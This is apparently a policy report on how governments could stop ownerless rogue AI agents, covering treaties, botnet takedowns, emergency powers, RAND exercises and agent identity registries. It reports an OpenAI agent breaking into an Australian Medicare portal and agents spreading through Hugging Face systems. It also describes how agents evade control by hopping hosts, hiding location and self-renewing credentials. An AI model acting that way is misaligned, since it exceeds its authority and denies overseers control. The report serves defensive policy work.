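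The United Nations Convention against Cybercrime could eventually connect countries that have no such arrangement. China and Russia signed it in October 2025, but the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* does not list the United States as a signatory. The convention will take effect after 40 countries have joined, according to VietnamPlus' *Top leader signs decision ratifying Hanoi Convention*. Only Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam had ratified it by the end of September 2026, although the database records new signatures that month from countries including India, Indonesia and the Netherlands.

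Governments are trying to extend the UN convention. Anjum and Abdalla (2026) report in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* that China wants companies that provide technical support or payment services to face possible liability if they knew, or should have known, that customers were using their services for crime. Such a rule would pressure a host that ignored warnings about an agent. But it would still depend on somebody committing a crime, and the proposals that mention AI treat it as a tool that people misuse.

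### Orders for data and orders to stop

Some laws let investigators skip the foreign government and go straight to a company. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 confirms that an American provider must hand over data it controls even if the data is stored abroad. It also allows agreements under which a foreign government can send orders for data directly to American companies. Britain's agreement took effect in 2022 and Australia's in 2024.

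The EU's e-evidence rules have applied since 18 August 2026. A judge or prosecutor in one participating country can order a provider in another to produce data within ten days, or within eight hours in an emergency such as an imminent threat to life. Companies from outside the EU must appoint someone in the EU to receive these orders.

Neither law lets anyone order a company to stop a service. Officials may learn from an order for data who paid for the server and where its other connections lead, but they need some other power to shut the server down. An agent could also move before a host answers the order. Suppose it changes hosts every six hours and each host takes eight hours to answer. The first answer would describe a server the agent had left two hours earlier, and officials would fall another two hours behind with each further move.

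| Instrument | Status | What it offers | Can it stop an agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention | In force; 82 parties in June 2026 | Preservation, searches and evidence through the other government | Possibly, if local police remove the files or take the server |
| Second Additional Protocol | One party short in June 2026 | Direct requests for customer details; faster help in emergencies | No |
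| UN Convention against Cybercrime | Three ratifications by late September 2026; needs 40 | Cooperation on electronic evidence of serious crimes | Possibly, through local searches and seizures |
| US CLOUD Act | In force | Data that American providers control, wherever they store it | No |
| EU e-evidence rules | In force since August 2026 | Data directly from providers in other EU countries | No |

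Countries can agree to let each other's authorities issue orders across borders. Since 2022, an authority in one European Union country has been able to order a host in another to remove terrorist content within an hour. The host's own government can review the order afterwards. An agent's files would rarely count as terrorist content, but a similar law for dangerous software could let a French authority order an Irish host to remove an agent that was attacking French hospitals, without waiting for Irish officials.

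### Emotet

Police can disable software across several countries, but the best-known operations took a long time to prepare. Emotet began in 2014 as software for stealing bank details. Its operators later sold other criminals access to the computers it infected. According to the US Department of Justice, Emotet infected more than 1.6 million computers between April 2020 and January 2021.

German police began investigating Emotet in August 2018. Britain's National Crime Agency spent nearly two years helping to map its several hundred servers in different countries. Investigators needed the map because infected computers could switch to another server if one went offline. Seizing the German servers alone would have warned the operators and left the rest of the network working.

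In January 2021 authorities in the Netherlands, Germany, the United States, Britain, France, Lithuania, Canada and Ukraine acted together. Germany seized 17 servers, and Dutch police took control of two of the three main servers. Ukrainian police raided properties linked to suspected operators. Each country used its own powers at home, while Europol and Eurojust, the EU agencies for police and judicial cooperation, coordinated the timing.

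The police also replaced Emotet's software on the seized servers with their own version, which infected computers downloaded as if it were a routine update. The new version made them contact police servers, and on 25 April 2021 it uninstalled Emotet. The Department of Justice stressed that foreign officers, not FBI agents, had replaced the file on the overseas server. But infected computers all over the world downloaded the file, and their governments had probably not all agreed.

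Emotet returned in November 2021, less than ten months after the takedown. Computers infected with Trickbot, the botnet that Microsoft had disrupted in 2020, began installing a new version of Emotet. Police had removed Emotet from its victims' machines, but people with the code and access to another criminal network could still rebuild it.

### Operation Endgame

In 2022, German authorities started the investigation that became Operation Endgame. The first coordinated raids came in May 2024, when police from several countries took down more than 100 servers used by programs that install other malware. A second round in May 2025 disabled about 300 servers and 650 domain names.

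Between 10 and 13 November 2025, the operation also targeted Rhadamanthys, which stole passwords; VenomRAT, which gave criminals remote control of computers; and a botnet called Elysium. Authorities took down or disrupted 1,025 servers and seized 20 domain names. They searched nine places in the Netherlands, one in Germany and one in Greece, where police had arrested the main VenomRAT suspect a week earlier. More than 100 officers from countries including Australia, Canada, Denmark, France and the United States worked through a command post at Europol's headquarters in The Hague. Security companies supplied much of the technical information.

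The earlier raids had mixed results. Bumblebee, a program police targeted in May 2024, was back by October. DanaBot, a target in May 2025, reappeared about six months later. Repeated raids still made the criminals lose time and customers, and let investigators use the records from one seizure to plan another. A government could use the same approach against an agent that kept returning, but not if it had to end the danger in one attempt.

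Stopping an agent could take less time than these operations took to prepare. Police in both operations wanted to identify and arrest people, which takes longer than finding machines. They could also wait, because the harm from Emotet and DanaBot stayed about the same from week to week. In an emergency, governments could skip most of the criminal investigation.

They would still have to find the copies, and a map of their locations quickly goes out of date. Suppose an agent uses 300 servers and abandons a random tenth of them each day. About 219 of the original servers would still be in use after three days of preparation, but only about 13 after 30 days. OpenAI's agents needed less than 13 hours to spread through several of Hugging Face's systems, so even three days could be too slow if an agent were looking for new machines. Investigators would do better to look for something that changes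 less often, such as a shared wallet or update channel.

### The Medicare portal incident

Governments can't coordinate a response until somebody tells them what has happened. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, an Australian government website. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency responsible for the site, almost three months later.

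Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the delay from emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament.

| Date (Australian time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal at around 4–5am |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing old test and training runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips |
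| 11 September | Services Australia finds the email nearly 36 hours later |
| 15 September | Its staff confirm the flaw, tell Australia's cyber intelligence agency and take the portal offline |
| 19 September | The offices of the Prime Minister and other ministers, and the AI Safety Institute, learn of the incident |

According to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, 84 days passed between the agent's first access and OpenAI's email to the agency. OpenAI took about eight weeks to discover the incident and another four to report it. The company put cases that affected outsiders on what it called a "Slow Track", partly for security reasons. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had admitted the company's procedures were not good enough. The government was also slow, because staff checked the inbox only once a day.

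The harm was small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles calling the impact "relatively minor". But the agent had run commands on a government server and created a test file there. It could have left something more dangerous, and because OpenAI did not notice at once, Services Australia would have had nearly three months less to find it.

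The formal process for international requests caused none of this delay. Australia and the United States are close allies, and OpenAI was willing to help once it had sent the email. A treaty that made governments answer each other within an hour would have saved very little time. If no operator had controlled the agent, no company would have searched its logs, and Services Australia might never have found out.

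### When the other government refuses

A host that ignores foreign courts may still obey the police in its own country. Investigators who want to stop the copy of Pellwick's agent on the foreign server should therefore approach the government of the country where the server is located, as well as the host. Stopping the copy is difficult if that government won't act.

International law forbids a state from knowingly letting others use its territory to violate other states' rights. The International Court of Justice applied this rule in 1949 when it held Albania responsible for failing to warn British warships about mines in its waters. The rule suits ownerless agents unusually well because it depends on what the government knew and could have done, not on who launched the attack. Once American officials had sent the foreign government the server's address and evidence of the attacks, that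 government could no longer plausibly claim it didn't know about them.

Governments disagree about whether this duty binds them in cyberspace. France, Germany and the Netherlands think it does. Britain and the United States have questioned whether state practice supports a binding rule. In 2015 a group of UN experts listed a version of it as a voluntary norm.

This disagreement affects what a victim state can do. If a state breaks an international obligation, the injured state may take *countermeasures*, acts that would normally be unlawful but are excused because they aim to make the other state comply. Countermeasures must be proportionate, must not involve force and should be reversible where possible. The injured state must usually ask the other to comply first, although it can take urgent steps to protect its rights. Suspending the agent's process remotely would fit these conditions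 better than wiping the server. But if the foreign government has no duty to stop the agent, its inaction breaks no obligation and can't justify a countermeasure. The United States has questioned that duty, so it would have trouble justifying countermeasures on this basis.

A state can plead *necessity* to excuse an otherwise unlawful act if that act is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. The plea is available even if the state affected by the act has done nothing wrong. The act must not seriously harm another state's essential interests, and the state pleading necessity must not have contributed to the danger. In 1967 the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian oil tanker, ran aground outside British waters, and its oil leaked towards the coast. After other efforts failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn off the oil, and no country protested.

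Courts interpret these conditions strictly. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's plea of necessity for abandoning a dam project with Slovakia, because the environmental dangers were too uncertain and Hungary had other ways to deal with them. An agent shutting down emergency care in dozens of hospitals might meet the conditions. Pellwick's agent, which twice disabled one hospital's booking system, almost certainly would not, since the hospital could block its traffic. The foreign government might also argue that the United States had contributed to the danger by letting an American company release the agent.

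### Remote action without consent

Governments also disagree about whether remotely switching off a foreign server is unlawful. France says that breaking into computer systems on its territory can violate its sovereignty. In 2018 Britain's attorney general said that international law has no separate rule of sovereignty for cyber operations that fall short of intervention in another state's affairs. On the British view, a brief operation that suspended one criminal's server might need no special excuse.

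Some governments treat remote police work from abroad as an offence. In 2000 the FBI lured two Russian hackers to Seattle with fake job interviews, captured their passwords and used them to copy files from computers in Russia. An American court allowed the evidence. In 2002 Russia's security service charged one of the FBI agents with hacking.

Other operations have attracted much less opposition. In 2019 French police took over a server in France that controlled the Retadup malware and used it to make more than 850,000 infected computers delete the program. Many of those computers were in Latin America, so the French operation changed computers abroad, much as the Emotet update did. The absence of well-known protests suggests that governments tolerate foreign police removing malware from their citizens' computers. It is much weaker evidence that they would tolerate foreign police shutting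 down a server that a local company had rented out.

Officials may not know which country's consent they need. The strangers' computers on the decentralised market could be in any country, and an agent can hide its location. Dutch law lets police hack into a computer when they can't reasonably find out where it is, but expects them to seek the other country's help once they know. This seems a sensible rule for a first attempt to suspend an agent, though it would be hard to defend if officials avoided finding out the location.

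### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China share no cybercrime treaty, but they have had a bilateral legal assistance agreement since 2001. On 25 September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the White House announced that the two countries would create a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. China's State Council confirmed this the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets out both statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "SI", for super intelligence, President Trump's preferred term.

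The announcement of the US-China channel for AI incidents gave no starting date and didn't specify which incidents would qualify or what information each side would share (InfoCom, *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ*, 2026). On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described the channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, public statements still didn't specify who would staff it or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

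Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). None of these accounts reported that the incident channel had opened.

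Trump's position makes a broader agreement unlikely. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he rejected any "globalist" regulation of AI, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. The next day he suggested that the United States and China could work together on safeguards, according to the state-run Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). A channel for warnings fits both statements because it doesn't limit what either country can build.

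In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy specialist Paul Triolo suggests that an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country could trigger a warning. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on serious harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would alert officials to incidents like the Medicare break-in while they were still minor. Chan's would produce fewer false alarms, but officials might not learn of an agent until it had spread.

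Triolo also thinks both governments first need to make their own companies report serious incidents. The Medicare case supports him, because the US government couldn't have warned Australia's about something OpenAI hadn't noticed. The AI Kill Switch Act would create a federal reporting duty, but its 15-day deadline is far too long for a warning meant to stop an attack in progress.

Even if the channel carried no power to stop a system, it could keep one government from making the dangerous mistake of blaming the other for an ownerless agent's attack. If such an agent attacked Chinese hospitals from American servers, Chinese officials might reasonably suspect the US government. American officials could give them some evidence to the contrary by promptly sending the server's address and logs and then having the account closed. Chinese officials might still suspect a cover story, so the two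 governments should agree in advance what evidence each would accept.

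## Last-resort measures and the time needed to act

Before a government can stop an ownerless agent, somebody has to notice it, work out what it is and take charge. Afterwards, officials have to check that every copy has stopped and restore services. Delay before the stop order gives the agent time to spread. An agent that starts with ten copies and doubles them every six hours has 160 a day later, if it can find and pay for the machines. The United States and Britain have assigned responsibility for much of this work in ordinary cyberattacks, but neither is known to have published a plan for an agent that nobody runs.

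### From the first alarm to the restart

| Step | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the activity | Victims and companies; no agency has the job of looking for ownerless agents | The same |
| Identify the cause | The FBI investigates, but no agency has the specific job of deciding whether an AI system acted alone | The National Cyber Security Centre and the police investigate; AISI can advise |
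| Take charge | A joint group of agencies, for a major cyberattack | The department for the affected sector, or ministers meeting in the Cabinet Office |
| Order a stop | Depends on which law applies: the President, the Treasury or a court | Ministers, under the Civil Contingencies Act |
| Confirm that every copy has stopped | Nobody | Nobody |
| Restore services | Owners, with help from CISA | Owners, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre |

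In the United States, a 2016 presidential directive made the FBI responsible for investigating major cyberattacks and Homeland Security responsible for helping victims. The agencies coordinate through a joint group, but the directive gave that group no new power to give companies orders. In Britain, the health department would normally lead if an agent attacked hospitals. If the agent attacked hospitals, banks and water companies at once, several departments could claim the lead, and the Cabinet Office would have to choose between them.

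Identifying the cause can be slow even with good evidence, because investigators may be unable to tell whether the operator is hidden or missing. They could suspend an account like Pellwick's without knowing which.

On 16 October 2026, CISA, the National Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test AI agents. Under these practices, described in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, organisations should assume that agents will find gaps in their security, place decoys that raise an alarm if an agent escapes, and shut down affected runs automatically. Before restarting, they should check that their new controls would have caught the incident. This advice would probably have helped OpenAI in July, but it depends on an operator controlling the machines.

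The practices also define a *control incident* as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise limits set by its operator. Actions caused by an attacker's hidden instructions don't count. With an ownerless agent, officials may not know what limits the operator set or whether an attacker has since given the agent instructions, so they should respond without waiting to classify the incident.

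A message confirming a shutdown is weak evidence that everything has stopped. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article about military systems, describes a hypothetical operator who suspends a logistics system and sees a confirmation on screen, while another agent to which the system had delegated work keeps redirecting shipments. The article recommends checking such confirmations against independent records.

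With an ownerless agent, officials would have to watch for signs of surviving copies. Suppose each running copy has a 20% chance each day of touching a decoy. If a surviving copy keeps behaving as before, the chance that it goes unnoticed for 14 days is 0.8^14, or about 4%. A copy that deliberately stayed quiet, or a stored backup, could go unnoticed for much longer.

Restoring services can take longer than shutting them down. In September 2025 the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover shut down its systems to contain a cyberattack, and its factories stopped for about five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that estimates the cost of such attacks, put the damage at about £1.9 billion.

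### What exercises have found

RAND, an American research organisation, has run the most relevant published exercises. In four two-hour sessions that began in spring 2025, participants played senior officials advising the President. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the scenario, in which a cyberattack takes over vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, the participants learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading worldwide.

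The players wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan if China had attacked, but they wanted China's help to lock down networks if the attacker was a rogue agent. They couldn't do both, so they looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

They also thought the government was poorly equipped to shut systems down. They didn't know which infrastructure to disconnect first, so they relied on Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. They wanted a response plan written in advance, experts who could quickly analyse an unfamiliar model, and communications that would still work if the agent had compromised ordinary networks. They also wanted backups for finance, food and health care, and a private channel to China. Some thought the public should help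 by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared that people would destroy equipment needed for the recovery.

Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former US officials or their staff, and the rest were analysts. The scenario told them that the agents had already spread around the world, which partly explains their pessimism about stopping the agents. The finding about attribution is more convincing because players had the same difficulty in a very different scenario. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on its Societal Warfare games covers seven sessions, held between June 2025 and April 2026, of a scenario in which China exploited Americans' anger about AI. Those players also struggled to establish responsibility in time to respond, and noted that state and local officials might have to act before getting clear information from federal agencies.

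Government exercises have focused on more familiar problems. In June 2024, CISA brought together more than 50 experts from agencies and companies at a Microsoft site in Virginia. According to SecurityWeek, they practised responding to incidents that endangered an AI system, its data or systems connected to it. This is useful preparation for hackers attacking an AI system, but less useful for dealing with an AI system that is itself carrying out attacks.

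AI companies are also rehearsing for a worst case, as Curi (2026) reported in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*. According to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, the scenarios include a rogue AI damaging power, water or financial services, and the planning covers how to educate Congress afterwards. OpenAI said it doesn't treat its scenarios as inevitable. Officials would learn more by taking part in these exercises than by hearing about them after a disaster.

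### Gaps in existing plans

In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) write that there is no agreed point at which a loss of control becomes an emergency. They also warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. They recommend that governments agree on a definition and criteria for detection, track computing resources, consider mandatory incident reports and protect whistleblowers, and that developers run regular drills. Tracking computing resources seems the most useful of these measures against an ownerless agent, since it could work without the developer's help.

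Government planning is at an early stage. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave NIST the lead in adding AI to standards for incident response. Ten months later, a NIST presentation, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), was still "sketching the problem space". *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

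*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. For the impossible cases, it recommends investing now in resilience, which means restricting what an AI system could attack. Officials may not be able to tell the two apart during an emergency, so they would need that investment in either case.

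### RAND's assessment of global options

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers the most extreme case, an AI system that has spread around the world and threatens humanity or the survival of the US government. He examines three measures the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice. He leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre.

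| Option | Expected effect | Collateral harm | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulse | Might damage the electronics and power lines the AI system needs | Widespread loss of power and communications; possible nuclear retaliation | How much equipment would survive |
| Global internet shutdown | Slows copying and coordination, but leaves existing copies running | Disrupts finance, infrastructure, public safety and the armed forces | Whether enough network companies would act, and whether the AI system would find other routes |
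| Countering software | Uses up the AI system's computing power or deletes its copies | Less physical damage, but the software might itself escape control | Whether anyone could build software able to win |

The United States would create the electromagnetic pulse by detonating nuclear warheads high above the ground. The pulse creates damaging voltages in wires and circuits. Vermeer estimates that one detonation would produce a strong enough field over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the mainland United States would therefore take 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The detonations would also have to be spaced out in time to let the atmosphere recover.

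A windowless building with metal siding cuts the strength of the field to about a tenth, and large data centres may have similar protection. Nobody could find out how much equipment a pulse would disable without setting one off. Other nuclear powers might mistake the detonations for a first strike and retaliate. Vermeer doubts that the option is viable and points out that officials who know where the AI system is running can cut the power there instead.

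The internet has no central switch, so Vermeer considers three ways to disrupt it:

- The largest network companies could stop announcing the routes that tell other networks where to send traffic. Most of these companies are probably outside the United States.
- The operators of the domain name system's root servers, which help computers turn website names into numerical addresses, could shut them down. Nine of the 12 operators are American. But other servers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would probably work for about a day, and an AI system could use numerical addresses directly.
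- Workers could disconnect the exchanges where networks meet and the cables under the sea. There are more than 1,000 exchanges and 600 active or planned cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables might disrupt most traffic, but the rest could take other routes.

Even a successful internet shutdown would contain the AI system but not stop it, and people would then have to find its copies without using the internet. Each copy of Pellwick's agent has its own weights, so all three would keep running until their prepaid rent ran out. They couldn't attack the hospital during the shutdown, but the hospital would also be offline.

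Two kinds of software could counter a rogue AI. *Digital vermin* would copy themselves onto the same machines as the rogue AI and use up the computing power it needs. They could contain a kill switch for use after the crisis, but the rogue AI might find the switch and use it first. A *hunter/killer AI* would find and delete copies of the rogue AI. It could have whole data centres to itself, while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power wherever it could. But the more independence the hunter/killer AI's makers gave it, the harder it might be to control.

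Vermeer thinks software is more likely to work than the other two options, though he calls it highly speculative. The software would also have to enter innocent people's computers in many countries, which goes far beyond what the Coreflood court allowed. If officials used both software and an internet shutdown, they would need to release the software first, because it would spread over the networks they planned to shut down.

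He concludes that governments should plan together before a crisis so that each can act quickly in its own territory. Preparing coordinated local shutdowns seems more useful than working on electromagnetic pulses, because the same preparation would also help against a much less dangerous agent.

### What happened when countries cut off the internet

Egypt's government ordered internet providers to disconnect during protests in January 2011, and most of the country's internet routes disappeared within about half an hour. Noor, a smaller provider whose customers included the stock exchange, stayed online for several more days. Some Egyptians used telephone lines to dial providers abroad. The OECD estimated the direct cost at $90 million or more over five days, about 3% of Egypt's output in that time. The same share of the American economy would be roughly $2.5 billion a day. An American shutdown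 would probably cost more than that, because businesses today depend on the internet much more than Egypt's did in 2011.

Iran has more complicated connections than Egypt had, and in November 2019 it needed about a day to cut most of them. It kept a domestic network running for banks and other services, which reduced the harm. But copies of an agent inside Iran could have kept communicating over that network. Some Iranians have since used smuggled satellite terminals to get around shutdowns.

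These governments wanted to stop most people from communicating, so a few remaining connections didn't matter much. An agent, however, may need only one working link to coordinate its copies. Moving a large model takes far more bandwidth. DeepSeek-R1's 671 gigabytes of weights would take about three years to send over a 56-kilobit-a-second dial-up connection, but only about 15 hours over a 100-megabit-a-second satellite link. An incomplete shutdown could therefore slow the spread of a large model for a while without preventing its existing copies from working together.

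### Whether to prepare such powers in advance

Preparation helps governments act faster. RAND's players lost time on questions that officials could have answered beforehand, such as which systems to disconnect and which companies to call. Preparation also makes it easier to act lawfully. The Commerce Department used an export rule of doubtful scope against Fable 5 because it had no law written for the purpose. Passing such a law before a crisis lets a legislature set limits more carefully than a President's lawyers can in the middle of one.

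The case against giving governments last-resort powers is that they may use them simply because they have them. Access Now, a digital rights group, counted 296 internet shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024. Indian states have cut off mobile internet to stop students cheating in exams. In Kashmir, the government suspended internet services in August 2019 and did not fully restore fast mobile internet for 18 months. India's Supreme Court ruled in January 2020 that the government must publish its shutdown orders and cannot suspend the internet indefinitely, but Access Now still counted 84 shutdowns in India in 2024.

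Systems prepared in advance can also go wrong by accident. In January 2018 a Hawaii state employee sent residents a false warning of an incoming missile, and officials took 38 minutes to send a correction. Hackers, and possibly the agent itself, would also have reason to attack a shutdown system. In two of RAND's four exercises, players raised concerns about security and civil rights when they discussed putting shutdown switches in large numbers of products.

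The evidence of abuse is strong, but it mostly concerns powers over whole networks. A power to suspend one account for a few days would be much less useful to a government trying to silence its critics. Legislators could therefore prepare narrow powers in detail without creating new network-wide ones. Officials can also write contact lists, test backups and hold exercises without any new powers.

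### Triggers, time limits, review and compensation

Several American proposals from late 2026 include safeguards for emergency orders. California's government recommended a state shutdown power in a report published on 16 November. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that worked and lift the order once the immediate danger had passed. The state's emergency office would investigate after every order. The legislature would have to pass a law to create this power.

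Three days later, three members of Congress outlined a federal bill, the SAFE AI Act, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). The bill would let the government stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Bureau of AI objects in *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* that this phrase and California's "emergency" are matters of judgement, and that officials would have to interpret them under pressure.

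Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises a bill that Anthropic has drafted. The bill would let the government block a model only if officials could foresee that it might soon cause over $1 billion of damage, or kill or badly injure more than 50 people. The danger would have to involve a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model that had escaped from its developer. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would first have to persuade a federal judge in Washington.

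A numerical threshold makes the rule less vague, but somebody still has to predict the damage. American stock exchanges can automatically halt trading for 15 minutes when a main share index falls by 7% because everyone can see the index, but nobody can observe the future cost of a cyberattack. Anthropic's threshold is also very high. It may suit an order that withdraws a model from millions of users, but waiting for a billion-dollar threat before suspending one abandoned cloud account would make no sense. The evidence required should increase with the number of innocent people the order would affect.

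These proposals are aimed mainly at developers and would need changes to cover a company that rents machines to an ownerless agent. A fixed expiry date would be especially important, because there would be no owner to ask for the order to be lifted. A suspension of one account could last a few days and the isolation of a network a few hours, and a judge would have to approve any extension.

Getting a judge's approval first protects against mistakes but takes time. If an agent's copies double in number every six hours, a 12-hour wait leaves four times as many to find. Officials can undo a suspension, so they should be able to suspend an account immediately and go to a judge within a day or two. They should need approval beforehand to delete files or cut off other customers, unless lives are in immediate danger.

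Compensation has received less attention, although Sobel's rejected clause in Britain would have let the High Court award it. Paying one host for a few days' lost rent would cost very little. A national internet shutdown could cost billions of dollars a day, so a government might have to limit payments to the businesses that suffered most. The money should come from a central fund, because an agency that had to pay from its own budget might hesitate to act.

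## Rules that tie every agent to an accountable person

Emergency powers help only after an agent has caused trouble. Governments could act earlier by requiring every agent to have a verifiable link to a living person or existing company that is responsible for it. Fewer agents would then become ownerless, and hosts and payment services could refuse any agent without a valid link. Researchers have worked out many of the details, but very little of this is law.

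### How such a scheme would work

If Pellwick had launched its agent under such a scheme, a registry, which might be a government office or a licensed company, would first have checked that Pellwick existed and that a named director had agreed to answer for the agent. Banks make similar checks on new business customers.

The registry would then issue an identifier. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI and his colleagues compare this to identifying a particular Boeing 747, which also leads to information about other 747s. They would give an identifier to each *instance* of an AI system, such as a single chat session, because many agents run on the same model. A fingerprint of the weights can't tell those agents apart because, as *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) points out, all agents started from identical weights have the same fingerprint.

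Binding the identifier to the agent is harder, because anyone can copy a number. The registry would therefore issue a digital certificate stating that a particular public key belongs to Pellwick's agent, and the agent would hold the matching private key. When the agent tried to rent a server, the cloud company would send it a random number to sign with that key, then check the signature against the certificate. An eavesdropper couldn't reuse the signature, because the next number would be different. But the private key is a file, and whoever copies it can pass for the agent. Pellwick could prevent this by keeping the key in a security chip that never releases it. Another paper by Chan and colleagues, *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), suggests using cryptographic checks on the software itself to establish where an agent came from.

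*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes requiring agents that take economically significant actions to have a valid registration, and requiring businesses that deal with agents to check it. Without the second requirement, an unregistered agent could use a host that didn't check.

The registry would revoke the certificate when Pellwick stopped being responsible, but only if someone told it, and a dissolved company won't. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the job of managing credentials to the deployer, the party that disappears when an agent becomes ownerless. It also recommends time-limited credentials, which would solve much of this problem because they expire even if nobody reports anything. If certificates lasted 30 days, an agent whose operator vanished at a random moment could use its certificate for another 15 days on average and 30 at most.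 Website certificates are also getting shorter lives. Browsers have often failed to check for revoked certificates, and the industry is cutting the maximum life of new ones from 398 days to 47 by 2029.

Short certificate lifetimes may tempt companies to automate renewal. If each renewal took two minutes, a company with 500 agents would need nearly 17 hours a month, so it might let a program or even the agents themselves handle renewals. An agent could then renew its own certificate long after the company had failed. For agents that can rent servers or spend large sums, the registry should require proof that a real person is present at each renewal.

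### What binds anyone now

*AI Identity* (2026) found in April that the United States had no federal law on AI identity and that no technical standard covered the whole process by which people delegate authority to agents. Existing rules and proposals each cover part of that process.

| Measure | Status | Whom it identifies | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU registration of high-risk systems | Law, but postponed to December 2027 | Providers of systems for listed uses, such as hiring | Most agents |
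| EU representatives for foreign model providers | In force since August 2025 | A contact for the model's provider | Whoever runs an agent on the model |
| Chinese real-name rules | In force | People who sign up for internet access, domain names or messaging | Which agent acted |
| Singapore's framework for AI agents | Voluntary | Whoever an organisation makes responsible for an agent | Organisations that ignore it |
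| US standards project on agent identity | Draft | Agents inside organisations | Outside agents from untrusted sources |
| US cloud customer rule | Proposed in 2024, not adopted | Foreign customers of US cloud companies | American customers |

*Law at the Speed of AI* treats the registration duty in the EU's AI Act as a first step towards registering agents. But the duty covers products, so thousands of running copies could share one entry. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the Act's high-risk rules, on which the duty depends. The Act's rules on representatives are a more useful model, because a representative who has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act must resign and tell the authorities. A law on agents could likewise require anyone who gives up responsibility for an agent to tell the authorities, so that they would know before it became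 ownerless.

Singapore's framework is the most specific about agents. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's media and technology regulator, IMDA, advises organisations to give each agent its own identity and tie it to a human user, a department or a supervising agent. Tying one agent to another is safe only if the chain ends with a person. IMDA concedes that current identity systems have trouble when an agent acts for several people or starts other agents. The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

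China's Cybersecurity Law has required users of many online services to give their real names since 2017. Since September 2025, AI providers in China have also had to put their name or an identifying code in the metadata of files their systems generate. Investigators could use that label to find the company that provided the model, but not necessarily the person who gave the agent its task. A user can also remove the label.

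NIST, the US standards institute, is working on agent identity. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how organisations should issue, update and revoke agents' keys, and whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only for one task. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the institute received over 600 formal responses. The project is meant to produce a practical guide, not a binding rule. Its first phase excludes external agents from untrusted sources, a category that would include ownerless agents. The guide could still help prevent ownerless agents, because a company that keeps a proper list of its agents is less likely to forget one when an employee leaves.

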